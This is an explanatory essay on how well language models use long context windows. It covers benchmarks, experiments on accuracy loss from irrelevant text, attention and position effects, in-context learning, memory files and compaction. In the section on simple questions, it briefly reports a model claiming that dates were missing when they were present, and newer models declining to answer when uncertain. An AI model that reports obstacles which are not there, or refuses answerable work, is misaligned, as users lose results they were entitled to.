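With an 80% threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol's effective length falls somewhere between these two ranges, and GPT-6 Astra's is at least as long as the test. MRCR can't measure the limit of a model that scores this well. A high score shows only that the model reliably finds and copies one passage among eight similar ones. Many tasks require relating a large number of passages to one another, which a model with a high MRCR score may not be able to do.

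### Following links through a long input

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is closer to that kind of task. It fills the window with a list of one-way links between points, each named by a string of random-looking characters. In the "parents" task, the model lists every point that links directly to a given point. In the breadth-first search task, it starts from a given point and lists every point a certain number of links away.

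Suppose the links are 3f → a1, 3f → 9c, a1 → 7e, 9c → 7e, 9c → b4 and 7e → d0. The parents of 7e are a1 and 9c, which a model can find by looking for every link that ends in 7e. To find the points two links from 3f, it first has to find a1 and 9c, then follow the links from those to 7e and b4. In a real problem the links are scattered across hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each step determines which links the model needs next. The names are arbitrary, so knowledge from training doesn't help.

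The score is F1, which penalises both missing points and wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × correct points listed ÷ (points listed + points in the right answer).

If the right answer has ten points and the model lists nine, eight of them correct, it scores 16 ÷ 19, or 84%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports these scores:

| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 | Parents, 1 million |
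|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Every model did worse on longer inputs and worse on the search task than on the parents task. At 256,000 tokens, the three Claude models found nearly all the parents. In four of its five runs, Mythos 5 missed only one point in the whole set. The same models scored 9 to 14 points lower on the search task at the same length. They could find individual links at that length, so the difference must come from having to find several in sequence or list more points.

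Score differences between companies are less certain than those between context lengths. The GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI, while Anthropic tested its own models with two corrections to the published benchmark. One gives an empty answer full marks instead of zero when the correct answer is empty. The other makes the search prompt ask for points at exactly the stated distance, whereas the original wording could also mean all points up to that distance. In the example above, a model that read the original wording that way would list a1, 9c, 7e and b4, and score 67% despite searching correctly. Neither problem seems likely to explain why GPT-5.5 lost 28 points between the two lengths.

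An average F1 score also doesn't show how errors are distributed across problems. Mythos 5 could have scored 79.4 by solving about four fifths of the problems perfectly and failing the rest completely, or by getting almost every answer partly wrong. The first would be much more useful to someone who needs complete answers. As with the 50-step tasks discussed earlier, one score can decline smoothly while another falls steeply.

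GraphWalks has limits as a guide to real work. If the list of links were in a file, a coding agent could write a short program that solved either task exactly, at any length. The benchmark is informative about problems that no such program can solve, such as tracing implications between passages of ordinary prose. But prose also has headings, repetition and a familiar structure that make it easier to search. Customers also can't reproduce the million-token scores, because those problems slightly exceed the one-million-token limit of Anthropic's public service.

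### Real documents and whole programs

LongBench v2, which Yushi Bai and colleagues released in December 2024, has 503 multiple-choice questions about real texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including long reports, sets of several documents, conversation histories, tables and code repositories. One group of tasks requires the model to learn something new from the text, such as how to translate an unfamiliar language. Human experts with search tools and a 15-minute limit answered 53.7% correctly. The best model that answered directly got 50.1%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned first, got 57.7%.

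These questions are much closer to what people want from a long window, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of length. Each question comes with its own document, so a long document may have a harder question than a short one. Guessing alone gives 25%, and a model may know something about the subject from training. Many models in the original comparison had windows of only 128,000 tokens, and the testers cut the middle out of any text that didn't fit, so a wrong answer could mean that the model never received the relevant passage. None of those models reached the 80% threshold at any length, so the threshold isn't useful here.

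Anthropic has also moved towards realistic tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no GraphWalks scores and uses ProgramBench as its only test of long context. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line utilities to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic used 166 tasks and scored the results with hidden tests of behaviour. Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure because the tasks fill contexts of many lengths, up to the full million tokens, and resemble developers' real work.

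Each model worked in up to five episodes, each starting with an empty window of up to a million tokens and the code left over from the previous episode. Opus 4.8 passed 80% of the hidden tests after one episode and 90% after five. Mythos 5 went from 84% to 93%, and Opus 5 from 83% to 93%. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 87.6% for Fable 5.1, 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5 with a somewhat different setup.

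ProgramBench can't measure effective length because it doesn't vary the input length while holding the task fixed. A good score could reflect better programming as easily as better use of a long window. Still, the results are useful to compare with those from GraphWalks, where Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos 5 by 11 points on million-token searches. On ProgramBench, it trailed by only 4 points after one episode. With code on disk, a model can reopen a file instead of relying on what it read 600,000 tokens earlier, and it can run the program to find mistakes. Weaknesses in using a long window may therefore matter much less in this kind of work than a retrieval benchmark suggests.

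### Do models use half their window?

Each context length that RULER tests is double the previous one, so a model with a 128,000-token window can have a measured effective length of 50% or 100% of the window but nothing in between. RULER puts both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B at 50%. These results can easily give the impression that models can use 50% to 65% of their stated window, which is a common rule of thumb.

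The 2025 data from Epoch AI don't support the rule. Of the 51 entries with an 80% length, 49 are below 15%, and the median is about 1%. Only o3 falls between 50% and 65%, and the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is above that range.

More recent models do much better, but the GraphWalks scores don't settle on a typical share either. Drawing a straight line between each model's search scores at 256,000 and one million tokens, in the way that Epoch AI does, gives these approximate effective lengths:

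| Model | 90% threshold | 80% threshold | 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 290,000 | 950,000 | Over 1 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 150,000 | 510,000 | Over 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 190,000 | 410,000 | 880,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120,000 | 190,000 | 310,000 |

These estimates are rough because they rest on only two scores per model, and those below 256,000 tokens are extrapolated. Even so, the share of a million tokens that these models can use ranges from 12% to 100%, depending on the model and the threshold. Only one figure in the table falls between 50% and 65%. On the parents task, all three Claude models would stay above 80% for the full million tokens.

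There is little reason to expect effective length to be a constant share of the stated window, because effective length depends on the task and the stated window is partly a commercial decision. If Meta had limited Llama 4 Scout to five million tokens, its share would have doubled without any change in the model's abilities. Since then, effective lengths have moved closer to stated windows, partly because the windows are growing more slowly. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the same as several models from 2024.

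These scores decline gradually, with no sign of a length at which a model suddenly stops being able to use its input. The useful size of a window therefore depends on how many errors a user can accept, and also on what the window costs to fill. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, it allowed up to ten million tokens of work per question but set compaction to start at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window.

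## Experiments on why long inputs reduce accuracy

Benchmarks show that accuracy falls as inputs grow, but they often can't show why. A longer GraphWalks problem, for example, also has a larger network to search, so a model may do worse because the problem is harder. To isolate length, researchers keep the problem the same and add text that the model doesn't need. Accuracy usually falls, but researchers disagree about whether the cause is the amount of added text or its content. If it is the content, users can avoid most of the loss by choosing what they put in, whereas if it is length, every token they add lowers accuracy.

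### Simple questions in longer texts

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models for Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI developers. They ran variations on the needle-in-a-haystack test at eight text lengths, with the needle in 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning. The better models could answer even these less similar questions when the text was short, so the questions themselves were not too hard.

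The content of the extra text also mattered. In one test, the needle was a sentence about a college classmate who had advised writing every week. The researchers added distractors, similar sentences that don't answer the question, such as one in which a professor advised writing every day. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which would make no difference if only length mattered.

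A more realistic test used 306 questions about past conversations. Models answered them from either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version, and reasoning before answering narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that it couldn't calculate the number of days between two events because the dates were missing, although the history included them. This comparison doesn't show whether a model failed to find the relevant parts or found them but failed to use them.

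### When the model can find the evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's ability to find information in a long input from its ability to use it. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put unrelated essays between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question, and counted the recitation as correct only if every token matched. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems correctly, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Across models and tasks, accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85%.

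The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell on every task for both open models, Llama and Mistral. The researchers then put all the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence sat next to the question, and accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but kept both at their positions in the long input. The table shows accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 masked filler tokens.

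| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, hidden filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, hidden filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths problems | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost seven points on school maths and about three or fewer on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on school maths. But Claude's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so Claude probably often failed to give a usable answer. Claude's published figures are also identical on two different tasks, which suggests a mistake in the table.

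### Reciting the evidence first

These results led Du and colleagues to a simple remedy. The model first copies out the relevant evidence from the long text. The software then gives it a new prompt containing only the problem and that evidence.

Recitation raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on school maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added. Accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays, so recitation seems to help a little for reasons unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained up to four points on question-answering tasks from the RULER benchmark.

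The remedy depends on the model copying the right passages. Du and colleagues didn't report RULER results for the open models, because those models' retrieval failures lowered their scores. When recitation works, the model searches the long window for relevant passages, then reasons from them in a much shorter prompt. An agent that searches files and opens only the relevant ones works much the same way.

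### Is hidden text a fair test of length?

Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that hiding tokens can create a separate problem. Models almost never see a long gap in positions during training, so the gap may reduce accuracy in a way that ordinary text of the same length would not.

Liu tested this with five small open models, which had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The filler was random numbers, random words or one sentence repeated. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 99% of the questions correctly. When Liu hid the same filler but left the remaining text at its original positions, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Hiding irrelevant text should not lower accuracy, so the loss must come from the gap in positions where the filler had been.

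Blank spaces may also be a poor control, because a long run of them apparently lowers the same model's accuracy much more than visible neutral text does. On exam questions, the model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

Liu's results weaken the two controls that Du and colleagues relied on most, but they don't show that length is harmless. Du and colleagues also found large accuracy losses with ordinary essays, which leave no gap. Liu tested exam questions with visible neutral text only up to about 4,000 tokens, and accepts that length may still affect reasoning. There is quite strong evidence, though, that neutral text does little harm to simple retrieval.

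### How other text competes for attention

Attention gives each token a share of a fixed total, so adding tokens can dilute the share that goes to the evidence. Suppose one relevant token has a match score that is higher than every other token's by a lead *d*. Among *N* tokens, its share is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *e*^(−*d*)).

With a lead of 10, the share falls as follows:

| Tokens in the text | Share of attention on the relevant token |
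|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 2% |

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that if the relevant token's attention score leads the others by a fixed amount, its share of attention falls toward zero as the input grows. To keep half the attention, the lead has to be about ln(*N*) for an input of *N* tokens, or 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. The required lead grows by only 0.7 with each doubling, and training may well produce a large enough lead when the other tokens are clearly irrelevant. That would explain why Liu's neutral filler did so little harm.

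Distractors are harder to overcome when their scores are close to the evidence's. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, illustrate this with 100 distracting documents. Suppose the right document scores 9, an easy distractor 1 and a hard one 8. With 100 easy distractors, the right document gets 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of them with hard ones cuts its share to 21%. Replacing the other 90 can lower it by at most another 21 points, so the first ten account for most of the drop.

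Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy. They kept the text at 128,000 tokens and varied the proportion of hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, models recovered more of the answers when less relevant passages of nearly the same length replaced the closest competing ones.

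Liu reports an even larger effect, but part of it comes from the design of the test. Many of the competing statements gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the text marked which code was right, so a person couldn't have answered reliably either. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens with at least one contradiction, accuracy was 25% to 52%, roughly what a model would score by guessing among the codes. With no contradiction, it was 97% to 100%, even though the text contained other statements in the same format. The experiment therefore shows that contradictory sources are a serious problem, but it is weaker evidence about whether models can pick out a correct answer from similar material.

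Removing distractors from a text often brings little benefit. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the text, and that removing hard distractors made a large difference only when almost none remained. Their study set out to measure competition from distractors, but the results suggest that both competition and length matter.

### Distances that training rarely covers

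A model may also use distant text poorly because its training included few examples of long distances between tokens. A text of *N* tokens has *N* − *d* pairs of tokens that are *d* positions apart, so a 2,048-token text has 2,047 neighbouring pairs but only one pair that spans its full length. Many training texts are shorter than the context window, which makes long distances rarer still. Mohsin and colleagues cite a large collection of web text in which fewer than 20% of pairs fell in the upper half of the possible distances. Training therefore makes fewer adjustments to connections over long distances.

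The way models represent position adds another difficulty. Many use rotary position embedding, which treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on how far apart they are. The pairs rotate at different speeds. In a typical setup for Llama 3, the fastest makes more than 5,000 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

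*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that these speeds involve a trade-off. The fast pairs help the model tell neighbouring positions apart, but over long distances they add something close to random noise to the match score. This noise can change which of two words matches better. A query for a country might match "France" better than "chair" at one distance but worse at another. Relying more on the slow pairs makes the ranking steadier but neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any given comparison beyond some length must have at least one of these problems.

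The proof applies to comparisons within a single attention head, but a real model has many heads that can do different jobs. Wu and colleagues found that adjusting the fast pairs, without retraining, raised accuracy by up to 20 points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B. These were the best results among many tests, but they show that some of the lost accuracy can be recovered. These distance effects could also explain why hidden filler reduced accuracy so much in Du and colleagues' experiment.

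### Shorter reasoning

Irrelevant text also makes models reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad-level maths problems, presented alone and after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
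|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |

The models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. A closer analysis of two of the models on 30 problems found that accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. Easy problems may not need the extra reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the question followed an unrelated exchange, but its accuracy fell by only about one point.

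The Shakespeare extract didn't seem to confuse the models. Rodionov and colleagues found only brief remarks in Qwen3-32B's reasoning that the extract was irrelevant. The model reached its first possible answer with about 12% fewer tokens than usual, but the checking that followed was 36% shorter. To test whether the surrounding text caused this, they took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt had no extra text, and in 46% when it had 16,000 tokens of extra text.

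Shortened reasoning explains only part of the loss of accuracy. The researchers trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text added, and its reasoning returned to nearly its normal length. Its accuracy still fell by 2.3 points when they added 32,000 irrelevant tokens, compared with 3.1 points before the training. Asking models to think as hard as possible didn't prevent the shortening. Gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more with this instruction, with or without the Shakespeare extract, so the extract still halved the length of its reasoning.

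Something similar may happen in agents. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four leading models on long searches and found that the models gave up, or offered uncertain wrong answers, well before their context windows were full. Methods that kept the context shorter helped by keeping the models searching.

### Length compared with other sources of difficulty

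Padding experiments can show that length reduces accuracy, but not by how much in realistic tasks. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect from 6,550 questions about real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Besides length, they measured three properties of each question. *Scope* is the share of the text that the answer depends on. *Dispersion* is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. *Reasoning depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent steps leading to the answer.

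Suppose a 100,000-token report contains two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, with 9,900 tokens between them. Scope is 1%, and dispersion is 9,900 ÷ 99,000, or 10%. If the model has to look up a figure in each passage and then compare the two figures, the depth is two rather than three, because the lookups don't depend on each other.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the scores of four AI models from 2026, allowing for differences between tasks and between the AI models. The table gives the estimated change in score when one property rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a task and the others stay the same.

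| Property | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Scope | −2.1 points |
| Context length | −1.7 points |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 points |
| Dispersion | −1.1 points |

Length affects accuracy about as much as the other properties do, and none of the effects is large. The same increase in length lowered accuracy by 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and by 2.0 points when it was spread out. Qin and colleagues call the decline with spread-out evidence sharp, which seems too strong for a difference of this size.

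These figures may understate the effect of length. Every text had at least 32,000 tokens, so the study couldn't measure any loss at shorter lengths, where Du and colleagues found much of the loss in their experiments. The questions also differed from one text to another, and statistical adjustment can't remove every difference. The estimate for reasoning depth is uncertain too, because the two AI systems that mapped the steps agreed on the depth only 66% of the time.

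For agents, the number of dependent steps may matter more than input length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents working with their normal history, a compressed history and a history padded with extra text, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Padding lowered success on tasks of every length, but as the number of steps grew, success fell at about the same rate as with a normal history. It fell faster with a compressed history. Cutting the context can therefore do more harm than leaving it long if it removes something a later step needs.

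### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Average accuracy usually falls gradually as the input grows, but a model may fail suddenly on a particular problem. Liu measured the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention that went to the evidence and found almost no loss until that share fell to about 35%, after which the loss rose steeply. Averaging over many questions hides these sudden failures, as it hid the sudden answers in the reasoning experiments.

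A gradual rise in failures can also look like a hard limit if a study tests only the shortest and longest texts. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested models on rewriting a text while replacing certain words according to a set of rules. The odds of a model losing its place rose roughly with the length of the text to the power 3.5, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 11. If the chance of failure starts at 1%, it reaches 10% after one doubling, 56% after two and 94% after three. Longer texts also required longer answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of input length.

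Newer models don't always handle length better. Hong and colleagues gave the same tests to several generations of models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better than newer Claude models at copying long runs of repeated words, up to its output limit of 8,192 tokens. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also did worse than older Claude models on the full conversation histories, largely because they declined to answer when uncertain. The small effects in Qin and colleagues' study and the near-perfect retrieval scores of 2026 suggest that models have improved since then. Models from late 2025 and 2026 still shortened their reasoning, though by amounts that varied a lot.

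### What this means for a larger window

Nearly all of these experiments add text that the model doesn't need, so they measure the harm from filling a context window but not the benefit. In practice, people add text because it may contain something useful. Suppose a user's documents contain the answer 60% of the time, and the model answers correctly in 95% of those cases, so it succeeds 57% of the time overall. If adding more documents raises the chance that the answer is there to 80% but lowers the model's accuracy in those cases to 80%, overall success rises to 64%. The extra documents do harm only if that accuracy falls below about 71%.

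A larger context window adds usable memory, but less than its size suggests, and how much depends on the text in it. Neutral text reduces accuracy only slightly in simple retrieval, while a few misleading passages can reduce it a lot. A user can limit the loss by leaving part of a large window empty, or by having the model recite the evidence and work from that.

Recitation is least useful for the tasks that most need a large working memory. The investigator from earlier, who is looking for two contradictory notes among 1,000, can't ask the model to copy out the relevant notes first, because the model can't tell which notes are relevant until it finds the contradiction. It has to find the contradiction with all the notes in its input, where competing text and long distances make the task harder.

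## Tests that give a fixed model more to remember

To measure what a model gains from a larger memory, a researcher has to keep the weights fixed, add material the model needs, and see whether it can do something it couldn't do before. Some tests put the material in the prompt, while others give the model a memory tool or use compaction.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, so almost none of it appears in models' training data. In 2024 Google put a 500-page Kalamang grammar, a dictionary and some translated sentences into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google reported that the model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The result seemed to show that a long context window lets a model learn a subject by reading a textbook.

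Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of the book the model was using. They gave the book's translated examples and its grammar explanations separately to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation, with 100 for a perfect match.

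| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations of grammar | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The prompt alone roughly tripled the score, so the model gained an ability that its weights didn't supply. But it needed only a small part of the book. The glossed sentences were less than a quarter of the book's length, yet they came within 0.7 points of the whole book's score for translation into Kalamang. The explanations alone also raised the score a lot, but they added almost nothing once the model had the examples. A prompt with only about 800 words of the book's example sentences scored 38.9 for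 translation into Kalamang, higher than the whole book.

Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the same sentences, and it came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang. The sentences evidently helped whether a model was trained on them or read them in its prompt. Grammatical knowledge did help with a different task, telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, but a structured list of the language's grammatical features, about two thirds as long as the book, worked better than the book. The Kalamang results are therefore good evidence for in-context learning but weak evidence for very long windows.

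### More examples in the prompt

Longer windows also let users include hundreds of worked examples instead of a handful. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores rose log-linearly on nine of ten datasets, meaning that each doubling of the number of examples added about the same amount. Each further gain therefore requires more examples. If going from 10 examples to 20 adds three points, adding about three more points at 1,000 examples takes another 1,000. GPT-4o also improved on most of the datasets, but less steadily.

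Extra examples don't help with every task. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) reports that Gemini's accuracy rose steadily with more examples on tasks that depend mainly on knowledge, such as working out dates, but not on some tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. One of these was tracking seven objects as they change places, which closely resembles the swap problem described earlier. A plausible reason, based on the theory, is that a thousand solved examples give a model more to read but no more sequential steps for working out a new answer.

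### Learning new rules from the prompt

A few dozen examples can show a model the format of a task, but much professional work depends on learning rules and facts from documents. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test this kind of learning. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that models could not have learned in training, including the legal system of an invented country, altered versions of real technical documents, and manuals for new products. Each set took about 20 hours to prepare and comes with up to 12 tasks, making 1,899 tasks in total. Each task has an average of 16.6 criteria, and an answer must meet all of them for the task to count as solved.

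The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the material, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, according to *ContextGuard* (2026). A model can't apply an invented law it has never read, so having the material is a hard threshold for many of these tasks. But that threshold depends on whether the model has the information, not on how much room there is for it. The average input is 10,400 tokens long and the longest is 65,000, so even the longest would have fit in the largest context windows of late 2023.

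This all-or-nothing score exaggerates the difference, as it does for the 50-step tasks earlier. If every task had 16.6 criteria and a model met each one independently, a score of 23.7% would mean it met 92% of the criteria, and a score of 0.9% would mean it met 75%. The true figures are probably lower, because failures cluster in the same answers and some tasks have few criteria. Under the same assumption, meeting 97% of the criteria instead of 92% would raise the share of solved tasks from 24% to 60%.

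Most of the failures involved material the model had been given. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% overlooked something in the material, 62% misapplied something, and 35% broke a formatting instruction, and many did more than one of these. Stronger models overlooked less, but all ten models misapplied material in 60% to 66% of their failures. Giving GPT-5.1 more reasoning effort raised its score by only 2.5 points. GPT-5.2, a newer model, scored 18.1%, partly because it lost track of chains of cause and effect in long material.

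Models did worst when they had to discover a pattern instead of applying a rule stated in the text. They averaged 11.8% on these tasks, which use experimental data, observations or simulated environments, and GPT-5.1 scored 18.1%. These tasks resemble the test that Noah Smith's "cloud laws" would need, in which a model with fixed weights finds a new regularity in data it has just received. The data sets are small, though, averaging 16,700 tokens, and Dou and colleagues didn't compare reading all the data at once with reading it in pieces.

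Later work has raised the scores only a little. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods and found limited gains over putting everything in the prompt. It also traced over 95% of the detailed requirements it examined to the task or its material, mostly to an explicit statement. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) cites a best CL-bench result of 28.1%, from GPT-5.1 with a method that lists the requirements, drafts an answer and checks it against the list. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and current models may well score much higher. If they do, it will probably be because they use the text better, since the context window was already long enough.

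### Memory files

How much a memory tool helps depends heavily on the model using it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a test in which models played *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building card game. Access to files that lasted between games improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

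This design is more informative than most because it varies both the model and the memory. If the benefit came only from having somewhere to write, the two models should have gained about the same. But the published results are ratios, so the gains could have been 2 and 6 points or 10 and 30. Fable 5 may also be a better player overall, with more useful lessons to write down and more skill at applying them. The result therefore shows that a stronger model can get more from the same tool, but not whether note-taking itself improved.

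Anthropic's often-quoted 39% improvement for its memory tool is weaker evidence about memory than it appears, because it includes the effect of context editing, which automatically deletes old tool results from the window. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, Anthropic's September 2025 announcement about Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that improvement over the baseline for the two features combined, on an internal set of search tasks. Context editing alone improved performance by 29%.

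About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from context editing, which removes text. If the baseline agent had solved 50 of 100 tasks, context editing would have raised that to about 64 or 65, and adding the memory tool would have raised it to about 69 or 70. The memory tool's gain over context editing alone was about 8%. The announcement gives no baseline score, number of tasks or result for the memory tool alone, so the size of the tool's contribution is uncertain.

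In a separate test of web searches lasting 100 turns, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let agents with a fixed window finish jobs that would otherwise have failed when the window filled up. A longer window might also have let them finish, but at greater cost.

### Working past the end of the window

Compaction helps when a task is too long for the context window, and it should stop helping when the task fits. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5 are consistent with this. In the BrowseComp web-search test described earlier, the model scored 88.0% with compaction. On DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks whose answers are long reports, Anthropic left compaction off because it "does not significantly help for this task". Mythos 5 scored 86.4% without it, within a budget of 980,000 tokens.

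Anthropic's written results don't include a matching BrowseComp run without compaction, so they don't show how much compaction contributed to the score. A comparison with teams of agents that didn't use compaction is more useful. Ten copies of Mythos 5, each limited to one million tokens and able to message the others, scored 4.2 points higher than the single agent. A lead agent that delegated work to long-lived assistants scored 93.3%.

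The ten-agent team and the single agent had the same total limit of ten million tokens, but the team's was spread over ten windows, while the single agent had one window that the software repeatedly summarised. The team also finished 2.7 times as fast. Part of its advantage may come from trying more approaches at once, and teams tended to use more tokens in practice. But Anthropic found that long-lived agents needed fewer tokens than agents that started afresh for each subtask, probably, it thinks, because fresh agents use tokens rebuilding their context. Keeping the original text available therefore seems to help somewhat more than relying on a summary or a short briefing.

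### When rewriting damages notes

Many developers hope that agents will learn from experience by writing lessons in a memory file and revising them over time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that repeated revision can make the lessons worse. Their main test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The model received correct solutions throughout, so the faulty lessons could not have come from incorrect solutions.

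GPT-5.4 began with 19 puzzles that it had solved without memory. After ten rounds of revising its lessons on those puzzles, it solved only ten of them. That comparison probably exaggerates the damage, because some of the original successes may have been lucky. In ten runs on a broader set of 33 puzzles, accuracy averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of revision. With the final lessons, the model failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs, although it had solved each of those 13 at least once without the lessons.

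The researchers next restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its lessons while it worked through a stream of 400 puzzles and solutions. The stream was the same each time, and only the form of the memory changed.

| What the model kept | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that it could rewrite after every puzzle | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could add to but not change | 50.0% |
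| Lessons that it could add or delete but not reword | 64.0% |
| Lessons that it added without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The solutions themselves, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Keeping the solutions doubled the model's accuracy, but rewriting them as lessons kept only about an eighth of that gain. Rewording caused much of the loss, and earlier mistakes also affected later lessons. The model also lost some information the first time it summarised a solution, since even lessons written independently of one another were less useful than the original solutions. Updating the lessons less often helped, and final accuracy was 59% when the model saw 32 puzzles before each rewrite instead of one.

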